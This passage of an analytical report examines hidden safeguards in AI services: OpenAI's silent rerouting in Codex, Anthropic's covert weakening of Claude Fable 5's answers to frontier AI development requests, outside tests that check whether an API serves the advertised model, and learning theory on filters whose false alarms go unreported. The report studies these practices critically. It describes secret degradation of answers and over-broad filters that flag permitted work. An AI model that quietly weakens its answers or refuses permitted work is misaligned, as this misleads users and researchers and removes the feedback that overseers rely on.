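By April, Vaughan could tell developers to look for a banner, check the model field and report mistakes with the "/feedback" command. The banner text he quotes mentions "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but not the weaker model, so a user could read it and still not know that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI could also reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags, so the latest prompt might not have triggered the rerouting.

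The reports became much more specific. Vaughan describes a user who said the filter had flagged routine user interface changes in their own code. An OpenAI collaborator replied, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier." This is the most direct statement from OpenAI's side that individual reports help tune the filter, though a polite reply doesn't prove that anyone used this one.

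False flags continued even when interventions were visible. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that complaints from security professionals, game designers and others accumulated between May and July. After an update on 9 July, an automated check called Guardian began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. But users could name the version and the action that triggered the check, which gives an engineer far more information than a report of a "very different feeling".

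### Who finds a hidden switch

Both switches came to light because a few people examined technical data. Whether this happens depends heavily on how many users a fault affects. If each affected user independently has a probability r of sending an attributable report, the chance that at least one of n users does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The invented service in the first section had reporting rates of 0.1% for silent rerouting and 4.5% for visible blocks. With those rates, the chances are:

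| Users affected by the fault | At least one report, silent rerouting | At least one report, visible block |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 84% |
| 400 | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 4,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

A fault that the service hides is therefore likely to come out if it affects thousands of people, but probably not if it affects 40 toxicologists. The real difference between professions is likely to be larger than the table shows, because programmers know how to read logs and most toxicologists don't. This means Codex may have been one of the easiest products in which to discover a silent switch.

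A single report can prove that a fault exists, but it is almost no help in estimating how common the fault is. The Hacker News user could have been one of fifty people affected or one of fifty thousand.

The people who post are also unusual in ways that could mislead a developer. In the ChatGPT case, they included people who talked to a persona often enough to recognise its voice. A developer who corrected the router from their examples might stop it reacting to affectionate nicknames but leave it just as likely to flag a novelist writing about grief. The bias can also make a filter look worse than it is. People whose messages did show acute distress have good reason not to publish them, so the public examples will mostly be harmless.

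Once users know that a service switches models silently, they may suspect it even when it hasn't happened. In the Codex forum thread, one person claimed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI had been secretly testing different models on users. A developer then has to work out which of a growing number of complaints reflect real rerouting and which reflect ordinary lapses in quality. Labeling each answer with the model that produced it would largely have prevented this problem.

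Even skilled users could check their suspicions only because OpenAI left the real model's name in data they could retrieve. If a service removed the name, users could judge only by the speed and style of the responses. If it kept the same model but weakened the answer, the logged name would be the one users expected, so checking it would not reveal the change.

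## Hidden reductions in answer quality

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that weakened the model's answers without switching to another model. Anthropic described the policy in the system card, the 319-page safety document it published with the model, but the product didn't tell users when the safeguard had affected them. About a day and a half after the release, following loud protests from AI researchers, Anthropic announced that it would visibly switch flagged requests to another model instead.

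### The Fable 5 safeguard

The safeguard was for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included building pipelines for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and designing chips for machine learning. The company has since rewritten this part of the card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original. It listed three ways to make answers less effective:

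- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push the answer in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of added or adjusted numbers and leaves the rest of the model alone, so a service could keep a slightly altered version ready for flagged requests.

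Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the invented service from the first section, that would be 300 of the 1,000,000 requests. The share could be far higher inside the affected organisations. If they together sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their answers. If they were large customers and sent 1%, it would weaken about 3%.

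Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how serious the risk was. It expected the worst offenders to ignore the terms, so it wanted the model itself to be less useful to them.

### Protest and reversal

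Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter for AI research, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic promised such a filter within two days.

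Other critics disliked the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research and sabotage anyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried for people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Notifying users would not address Howard's complaint, but it would partly address Neyshabur's concern, because a cancer researcher who sees a notice can report a mistake or switch to another model.

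Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, under the new policy, flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8 and the user saw this every time. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to say that the filter "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research", and removed the 0.03% estimate. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

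### Could anyone check the false positives?

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because a hidden one could be narrower and could be released quickly "with very few false positives". A visible filter has to be broader because people can probe it.

This is plausible, and Fable 5's visible filters were broad at launch. Understanding AI found that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. The journalist could see the mistake and later check that it was gone. If Fable 5 had instead deliberately explained protein poorly, the journalist would have had little reason to suspect a filter.

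"Very few false positives" can mean that the filter flags few permitted requests or that few of its flags are wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 300 flagged requests came from people building competing models. The other 270 would be false positives and make up only 0.027% of permitted requests, but the filter's precision would be 10%, and nine of every ten weakened answers would go to someone who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's traffic estimate is also consistent with 270 of the flags being correct, which would make precision 90%.

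Users couldn't supply the missing number because they didn't know who had been flagged. Outside testers would also have struggled. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester would have to send about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. Testers could trigger it sooner by asking about pretraining, but they would still have to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

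Anthropic could have had reviewers label a random sample of flagged requests, but the reviewers might not have been able to tell a graduate student working on a thesis from a rival company, since both might paste in the same broken training code. It is also unclear whether flagging the student's request should count as an error, because the card did not say where ordinary research ends and "frontier LLM development" begins.

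A hidden filter that starts with fewer false positives than a visible one may still cause more in the long run. Suppose the visible filter starts with four times as many false positives a month, and user reports help the developer cut that number by 30% a month, while the hidden filter's number stays the same. The visible filter would produce fewer false positives per month from the fifth month on (4 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.96), and fewer in total by the end of the fourteenth. On these invented numbers, hiding a safeguard that lasts only a few months produces fewer false positives overall. But each hidden false positive probably does more damage, because a user may build on an answer without knowing it was weakened.

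### Where a poor answer comes from

A poor answer can come from a filter, but also from an ordinary mistake by the model, an unclear prompt or a fault in the company's servers. Let f be the share of requests that the filter weakens, and b the share of all other answers that are poor anyway. If every weakened answer is noticeably poor, the share of poor answers that the filter caused is:

f / (f + (1 − f) × b)

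If b is 5% and f is 0.03%, the filter causes about 0.6% of poor answers, so a typical user who blames the filter for a poor answer will almost always be wrong. With the same b, in an organisation where f is 30%, the filter causes about 90% of poor answers, but nobody there knows that f is 30%.

Companies find this difficult too, even with access to their own records. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated complaints about declining quality, though neither investigation concerned a safety filter.

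Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, until a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it much worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, and sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the model's options.

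Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely fell. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) quotes the company explaining that privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially ones that users had not reported. The complaints seemed to contradict each other because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

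For more than three weeks before that, the routing fault had affected a share of Sonnet 4 requests about 27 times as large as the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic later estimated for its hidden safeguard. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic could log every flag from a safeguard but didn't know the routing fault existed. Still, it suggests that neither users' complaints nor ordinary quality tests would have revealed a safeguard that affected so little traffic.

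OpenAI's investigation began with complaints that Codex had been getting worse since about mid-September. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the company's own use and its main product metrics had given no immediate sign of a decline. In late October OpenAI assigned a team to work solely on the investigation for a week. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. A bug that made the model change language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

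An improved "/feedback" command was especially useful because it let engineers trace a complaint to a particular conversation and the exact hardware that ran it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that hidden interventions cut off feedback, since a developer with a similar system could connect a complaint about a bad answer to a flag the user didn't know about. As with silent rerouting, though, the complaint wouldn't show that the flag was wrong.

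Anthropic received more complaints in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by the company, attributes them to three changes that affected different users at different times. On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, then reversed this on 7 April after users objected. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful.

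The last change was a small addition to the prompt. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail, and to keep the text between the model's actions even shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic removed the instruction after one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic missed the effect for weeks even though it had written the instruction, so users would have little chance of recognising a deliberate reduction in quality.

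| Problem | What it affected | Time from start to first fix |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days |
| Stray foreign characters (Anthropic, 2025) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 days |
| Compiler fault (Anthropic, 2025) | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Change of language (OpenAI, 2025) | Less than 0.25% of sessions | Start unknown; fix due within days of 31 October |
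| Deleted reasoning (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| Length limit (Anthropic, 2026) | Coding quality in Claude Code | 4 days |

User reports mattered in all of these investigations. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic thanked the people who had used "/feedback" or posted reproducible examples, and said they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". These users didn't need to know the cause, because nobody had intended the answers to be bad and so any bad answer was useful evidence. With a hidden safeguard, some bad answers are intentional, so a developer can't treat every complaint about a bad answer as a sign that something is broken.

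In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Users who believed this could rule out deliberate degradation as the explanation for a bad answer. The company released Fable 5 less than two months later.

### Testing a model from outside

Researchers have developed ways to check whether an API serves the model it advertises. Most of them were worried about companies substituting a cheaper or compressed model to save money, but the same statistical methods apply to a model weakened for safety reasons.

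Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from an API with answers from a reference copy of the model. Their test measures the distance between the two sets:

distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the API, E is the average, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources serve the same model, an API answer resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero.

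With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% across changes that included compressing the model and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different distributions of answers from Meta's published versions. Each check cost less than a dollar.

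*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported worse results for the same kind of test. Its power was below 0.2, and usually near 0.05, against compressed versions of smaller models. A power of 0.05 is about what chance would give a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test could also flag a genuine model because of differences in the software running it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their queries to look like normal traffic so that a provider couldn't spot them and send them to the real model.

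It is especially hard to detect a provider that changes only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case by scoring each answer separately:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token, sₜ is how surprising the token is to the advertised model, Hₜ is how surprising that model's own choice would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance. API-TAIL first adjusts for settings that vary among honest providers. It then counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. With 200 requests, of which about 10% went to the main substitute models, it detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The older tests by Gao and Zhu and their colleagues, adapted to the same conditions, never detected it in the short-answer trials. But API-TAIL failed completely in one setting where the substitute was the previous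 version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

If 0.03% of requests get weakened answers, a batch of 200 typical requests would contain no weakened answer 94% of the time, in which case no test could find one. API-TAIL also requires a copy of the advertised model, and Anthropic doesn't release copies of Fable 5.

A tester without a copy of the model can compare a service with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. If the average probabilities shift by more than random variation can explain, something has changed. Given one changed and one unchanged model, the method ranked the changed one as more suspicious about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. The team used the method to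 monitor 189 services for more than four months.

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities this method requires. All the tested methods also had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which was among the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5. A more basic problem is that the prompt "x" would never trigger a filter for frontier AI development. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise tests whether the model's parameters have changed between two dates, but a filter that weakens only flagged answers can leave the model unchanged for everyone else, including the person monitoring it.

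### Effects on research that measures the model

Understanding AI reports that critics of the Fable 5 policy worried it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. Vals AI could separate out the effect of Fable 5's visible refusals, but if the service hides an intervention, an evaluator gets a single score and can't tell which answers to set aside.

The error would have been largest on the subject the safeguard targeted. Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared that Fable 5 would speed up AI development elsewhere. An independent researcher who wanted to check whether that fear was justified would have given the public model tasks in AI development, received weakened answers to some of them, and probably concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

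More testing would help only if the researcher knew where to look. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher needs roughly this many tasks in each of two groups:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a safeguard lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 70% on the tasks it affects. If it affects every task, a researcher can detect the drop with 290 tasks per group. If it affects a tenth of them, the average falls by one point, to 79%, and the researcher needs about 25,500 per group. The researcher also needs comparison scores from an unweakened version, and in practice only the developer and its chosen partners may have those scores.

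Researchers already struggle with services that don't supply what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that offer access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the official service is unavailable. The audit found frequent failures in both usefulness and safety tests, and some services had made deceptive claims about which model they provided. The audit team committed to informing researchers whose papers had relied on these services. Those researchers can repeat their experiments through the official API, but if the official service secretly weakens some answers, they have no more reliable version of the model to use.

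The same problem affects scientists who use a model as a tool. Suppose a researcher asks for code to test a new training method, and a hidden safeguard makes the code slightly worse. The experiment fails, and the researcher concludes that the method doesn't work. Nobody complains about the safeguard, and the researcher may publish a negative result that other teams have no reason to question.

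## Training a filter when its false alarms go unreported

Developers retrain their filters because attackers find new methods and the main model keeps changing. Recent traffic is an obvious source of training examples, but an example helps only if someone knows whether the request was prohibited. When users can't report false positives, most of the developer's reliable labels may come from requests that the filter let through. Training on those labels alone can preserve the filter's mistakes and even add new ones. Computer scientists have studied this problem, known as "apple tasting", since the early 1990s.

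### The apple tasting problem

In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long described a learner, meaning a program that adjusts its own rule as it sees examples. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner sees an apple.
2. It either tastes the apple or throws it away.
3. If it tastes the apple, it finds out whether the apple was good. If it throws the apple away, it finds out nothing.

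Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one. The learner never discovers that it threw away a good apple. A safety filter fits the same scheme:

| Apple tasting | Safety filter |
|---|---|
| Taste the apple | Let the request through |
| Throw the apple away | Flag the request |
| Throw away a good apple | False positive |
| Taste a rotten apple | Miss |

This feedback is one-sided because the true label arrives after only one of the two possible decisions. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, because people often don't check messages classified as spam.

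The comparison makes AI filters seem easier to correct than they are, because anyone who tastes an apple learns its quality, while the developer of a filter still has to look for its misses.

A classifier can also get its labels from the cases it flags. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, treat tasting as an inspection. A card company that investigates a suspicious payment finds out whether it was fraud, but doesn't immediately find out about the payments it lets through. A safety filter works like this if the developer pays reviewers to examine flagged requests, which they can often judge from the text alone. The rest of this section is about a developer that instead depends on users to report false positives.

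Raman and colleagues use two cases to show how much the missing feedback can matter. In the first, there are many kinds of apple and all but one are good. The learner can taste every apple until it meets a rotten one, and then it knows the rule after one mistake. In the second, all kinds but one are rotten. If someone told the learner the truth about every apple, it could throw them all away until it heard that one had been good, and would again make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it learns the truth only about the apples it tastes, so it would never find out that it had thrown away a good one.

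The learner then risks making many mistakes whatever it does. Suppose there are a million apples, 1,000 each of 1,000 kinds, and only one kind is good. If the learner tastes one of every kind, it may eat up to 999 rotten apples. If it skips the tasting, it throws away all 1,000 good ones. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of apples. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that the mistakes still grow at roughly the same rate when the learner can choose which apple to judge next.

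A filter is easier to correct if it starts out narrow, because the developer can broaden it whenever someone finds a miss. Fable 5's biology filter started out broad, so Anthropic had the harder task of finding the permitted kinds of question among those the filter was refusing.

### Tasting some rejected apples

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's remedy was to taste some of the apples that look rotten. Their method takes an ordinary learner and randomly turns some of its rejections into acceptances, less often as time goes on. Raman and colleagues give the guarantee for this method. In the terms used for filters, suppose that with full feedback the ordinary learner would make at most M₀ misses and F₀ false positives. With one-sided feedback over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is then at most:

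M₀ + 2√(T × F₀)

The square root also appears in a simplified version where the learner tastes each rejected apple with a fixed probability p. Over T rounds, it tastes at most about pT apples that look rotten. It also repeats each of its F₀ instructive mistakes about 1/p times before tasting one of the apples and discovering the error. The sum of these two counts, pT + F₀/p, is smallest when p = √(F₀/T), where it equals 2√(T × F₀).

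With a million apples and F₀ = 10, the best p is about 0.3%. The learner then tastes about 3,160 apples that it expects to be rotten and throws away about 3,160 good ones, so it makes hundreds of times as many mistakes as it would with full feedback. But a learner that never tasted an apple it expected to be rotten might keep throwing away good ones for all million rounds.

For a safety filter, the equivalent is a holdout, a small random share of flagged requests that the service lets through. In the invented service from the first section, a 1% holdout would release 49 of the 4,900 flagged requests, about 40 of them permitted and nine prohibited. A developer might accept nine extra junk messages from a spam filter, but is unlikely to let a service answer nine requests about biological weapons that its filter had correctly flagged as dangerous.

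### Selective labels

One-sided feedback produces a dataset with selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which cases have a known outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in 2017. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses bail as an example. A judge knows every defendant's criminal history, but data on who reoffends before trial exist only for the defendants whom a judge released. Medical records have a similar gap, since only patients whose doctors ordered a test have a final diagnosis.

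The gap persists when a developer uses the data to train a new filter. Suppose the invented service replaces its filter and trains the new one on the 995,100 requests that the old one let through. The developer compares two candidates that behave identically on those requests. One still flags the 4,000 permitted requests that the old filter flagged, and the other lets them through. Both score the same on the labelled data, so the developer has no reason to choose the better one.

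The developer could instead include the flagged requests and count a flag as correct unless somebody complained, but this would be worse. Of the 4,900 flagged requests, 4,000 are permitted, so 82% of the examples labelled "prohibited" would be wrong. Making the blocks visible would help only slightly. After the developer removed the 180 false positives that users had reported, 3,820 of the remaining 4,720 labels, or 81%, would still be wrong. A new filter trained on these examples would learn to imitate the old one, including its mistakes.

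Reports are therefore much more useful as clues to a pattern than as corrections to individual labels. An engineer who spots the same fault behind a few reports can find and relabel the hundreds of similar cases that nobody reported. The reports still need checking. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz found that labels from user feedback had higher error rates than the best spam filters.

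### How a learner gets stuck

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that starting with a random sample can fail permanently to solve this problem. In this approach, the developer lets every request through for a short time, labels the results, and trains the filter on them. The filter is then meant to keep improving from the requests it accepts.

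Their learner is "greedy", which means that it accepts whatever currently looks good enough and retrains only on what it has accepted. Each case has a list of features x and a value y:

y = μ(x · β*) + noise

The weights β* are unknown, and μ is a known increasing function that turns the weighted features into an expected value. The learner should accept a case if its expected value is above a cut-off c. It receives y only for the cases it accepts.

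The theorem concerns a group that makes up a tenth of all cases and shares no features with the rest. The group should fall above the cut-off by a small margin τ, at most 1/√n′, where n′ is the number of its members in the initial sample. The expected total loss after T rounds, including n for the initial sample, is then at least a constant times (T − n)τ, so it keeps growing with T.

For a filter, y could be a reviewer's rating of how harmless a request was. Suppose the initial sample contains 1,000 requests, 100 of them from toxicologists, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 100 toxicologists' ratings then has a standard error of 0.1. If the true average for their requests is 0.1 above the cut-off, there is about a 16% chance that the sample average falls below it. If it does, the filter flags every request from a toxicologist. No new ratings of these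 requests arrive, and ratings of other requests contain no information about them. If toxicologists send the same share of the next million requests, all 100,000 of theirs would be false positives.

The opposite error, accepting a group that belongs just below the cut-off, tends to correct itself because the filter keeps receiving ratings for that group and the average eventually settles in the right place. But even if a group that belongs just above the cut-off passes the initial sample, a run of unlucky ratings can later push its average below the cut-off, where it stays because the filter stops receiving ratings for it. The greedy learner's lasting mistakes are therefore mostly false positives.

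The theorem depends on fairly special conditions. Real toxicology questions share much of their vocabulary with other chemistry questions, so a filter could learn something about them from requests it accepts. A larger initial sample also makes an error less likely for a group at any given distance from the cut-off. The loss in the theorem weights each mistake by its distance from the cut-off, so 100,000 mistakes at a distance of 0.1 add only as much to the loss as 10,000 at a distance of 1.

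Experiments give a more encouraging picture of greedy learning, though not for every learner. In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, Sculley (2007) found that one-sided feedback could "cripple" classical learners such as the Perceptron, which changes its rule only after a mistake. If the Perceptron gets labels only for the cases it accepts, the only mistakes it can observe are wrong acceptances, so every correction makes it stricter.

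But Sculley also found that the apple tasting remedy used more labels than the learner needed, and that two other approaches could do significantly better. One was active learning, in which the program chooses which labels to request. The other was an unmodified margin-based learner, which is trained to keep examples well clear of the line between the two classes. Such a learner can adjust its rule after a correct acceptance that was too close to the line, so its corrections don't all make it more likely to reject. The advantage held even when the target class was rare.

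The two results are compatible. Sculley measured how well the methods did on real data, whereas Jiang and colleagues proved that greedy learning fails on some possible populations. A filter could do well on a large benchmark while permanently wrongly flagging one small profession, since a group that makes up 0.1% of the test cases can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

As an alternative to tasting at random, Jiang and colleagues propose a learner that accepts a case if its estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty is above the cut-off. The allowance is large for cases unlike those already labelled and shrinks as labels arrive, so a few unlucky ratings alone can't exclude a group. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the average loss down to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee for a learner that trains once on an initial sample and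 then stops is weaker, at 1/ε³. The new method also beat several common ones on benchmark datasets.

A lender can reasonably use this rule, because an unusual applicant who defaults costs a known amount of money. A weapons filter that used it would let through the dangerous-looking requests that the developer understands least. A safer way to apply the same idea is to send those requests to a reviewer first.

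### When retraining makes the filter worse

Valdrighi and colleagues give a small example in which retraining on accepted cases moves the model away from the right answer, which is worse than getting stuck. They study performative prediction, in which models change the behaviour of the people they judge, as when users reword their questions to get past a filter. But their example works even if the population never changes.

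There are two kinds of request. Kind A, with x = −1, makes up 90% of traffic, and kind B, with x = 1, makes up the other 10%. All of them are permitted. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It estimates the probability that a request is permitted as:

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The service lets a request through if θx is at least 0. Training finds the θ with the lowest average log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the true label.

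If the developer had labels for every request, the average loss would be:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises as θ rises, so the best choice is θ = 0, at which the service lets everything through. But suppose the service starts with θ = 1. It then flags all of kind A and gets labels only for kind B. On those labels the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. With a maximum of 5, the results are:

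| | Loss on accepted requests | Loss on all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining (θ = 1) | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| After retraining (θ = 5) | 0.007 | 4.51 |

The developer sees the loss fall by almost 98%, but the true loss has almost quadrupled. The calibration is misleading too. The retrained model gives accepted requests a 99.3% probability of being permitted and flagged requests a 0.7% probability, but all the requests in both groups are permitted.

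The model is deliberately crude. It has one adjustable number and no constant term, so it can't give both kinds a high probability. A real filter with millions of adjustable numbers could, but nothing in the accepted data would push it to do so. The usual training metrics improve in this example, so a developer can't detect the problem by watching them.

To limit the damage from missing labels, Valdrighi and colleagues set a plausible range for the probability that each rejected case is good, then train the model against a pessimistic estimate of the loss within that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would have produced, and the bound tightens as the range narrows or fewer cases go unlabelled. In a simulated lending application, the method performed almost as well as training with every label. A developer with no idea how many flags are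 wrong can only set the range from 0% to 100%, which makes the guarantee very weak. Even a small number of trustworthy labels on flagged requests would narrow the range.

### How the threshold drifts

The threshold can go wrong even if nobody retrains the filter. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers, and no company has said it sets thresholds this way.

Take the invented service again, with M misses and F false positives per million requests. Suppose that each step towards a stricter threshold halves the misses and doubles the false positives. M × F then stays the same, and since the service starts with 100 misses and 4,000 false positives, it equals 400,000. Suppose also that a miss does 40 times as much harm as a false positive. The total cost is:

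40M + F

For a fixed product of M and F, this sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, so 40M = F. That gives M = 100 and F = 4,000, which means the service already has the right threshold.

Now suppose the team hears about every miss but only about a share r of the false positives. It adjusts the threshold until the costs it knows about are as low as possible, which happens when:

40M = rF

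Substituting M = 400,000 / F gives F² = 16,000,000 / r, and therefore:

F = 4,000 / √r

The reporting rates from the first section were 4.5% for a visible block and 0.1% for silent rerouting. With those rates, the threshold settles here:

| Reporting rate | False positives | Misses | Cost the team sees (40M + rF) | Actual cost (40M + F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
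| 4.5%, visible block | 18,900 | 21 | 1,700 | 19,700 |
| 0.1%, silent rerouting | 126,500 | 3 | 250 | 126,600 |

With silent rerouting, the filter ends up flagging almost 13% of permitted requests, and its precision falls from 18% to below 1%. The costs the team sees fall from about 4,000 at the original threshold to about 250, so the team could easily conclude that the stricter filter was a great success.

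With hidden quality reduction, r is 0 and the formula has no limit. Each further step removes some misses, and the team sees no added false alarms. After eight steps the filter would flag every permitted request. A real team would stop well before that, because customers would leave or complain that the model had become useless.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Each step has the same effect on misses and false positives, however strict the filter already is.
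- All false positives do equal harm, and a miss always does 40 times as much.
- The team learns of every miss.
- The reporting rate stays the same as false positives become more common.
- The team looks only at known misses and reported false positives when it sets the threshold.

A different trade-off between misses and false positives would replace the square root with another power, but F would still rise as r fell. The reporting rate could rise or fall, since frequent blocks make some people complain and others give up.

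The assumption about misses is the most doubtful. If the team learns of only a share s of them, it balances 40sM against rF, and the result becomes:

F = 4,000 × √(s / r)

The threshold the team settles on depends only on the ratio between the two shares. A team that learns of 4.5% of its misses and 4.5% of its false positives still reaches the right threshold. If it learns of only 1% of its misses and 4.5% of its false positives, F settles at about 1,900 and misses rise to about 212, so the filter becomes too lax. Hiding interventions makes a filter too strict only when the team is better at finding misses than false positives. This seems likely for the most dangerous subjects, where companies employ people to look for misses and a single miss can become news.

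Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter after learning of a way around it, much as the model would predict after a reported miss. It later loosened the biology filter, but this is only weak evidence that reports prevent drift, because Anthropic already knew that filter was too broad.

A strict threshold doesn't prove that drift has occurred, either. A team that believes a miss is 40 times as harmful as a false positive, but ignores unreported false positives at r = 0.1%, will set the same threshold as a team that deliberately uses a figure of 40,000. For help with a biological weapon, 40,000 might be too low, so a developer that chose it on purpose would have good grounds.

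Visible blocks reduce the drift but don't stop it, as the 18,900 false positives in the table show. To stop it, the team has to adjust the number of reports for the false positives that users don't report. If it knows that users report 4.5% of false positives, it can divide 180 reports by 0.045 to get the true total of 4,000. A moderate error in the rate does limited damage. A team that assumed 9% would end up with about 5,700 false positives, still far fewer than 18,900.

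Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives an unreliable estimate of false positives under silent rerouting. The team would expect four reports but could easily get two or six by chance, which would give estimates of 2,000 or 6,000 false positives even if it knew the reporting rate exactly. Under hidden quality reduction, the number of reports and the reporting rate are both zero, so the division gives no estimate.

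## Measuring accuracy from appeals and partial checks

If a developer knows what share of false positives its users report, it can calculate the total from the number of reports. But it can't calculate that share without already knowing the total. If it knows neither number, its knowledge of the classifier's error rate depends on which flagged requests someone has checked and who chose them.

### What missing labels leave open

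Suppose the developer of the invented service has correct labels for all 995,100 requests that its filter let through, and none for the 4,900 it flagged. The filter made 100 mistakes on the requests it let through and between 0 and 4,900 on the flagged ones, so its overall error rate is between 0.01% and 0.50%. The developer could truthfully announce that the filter is right at least 99.5% of the time, but it still wouldn't know whether 0% of the flags are wrong, or 100%, or any share in between.

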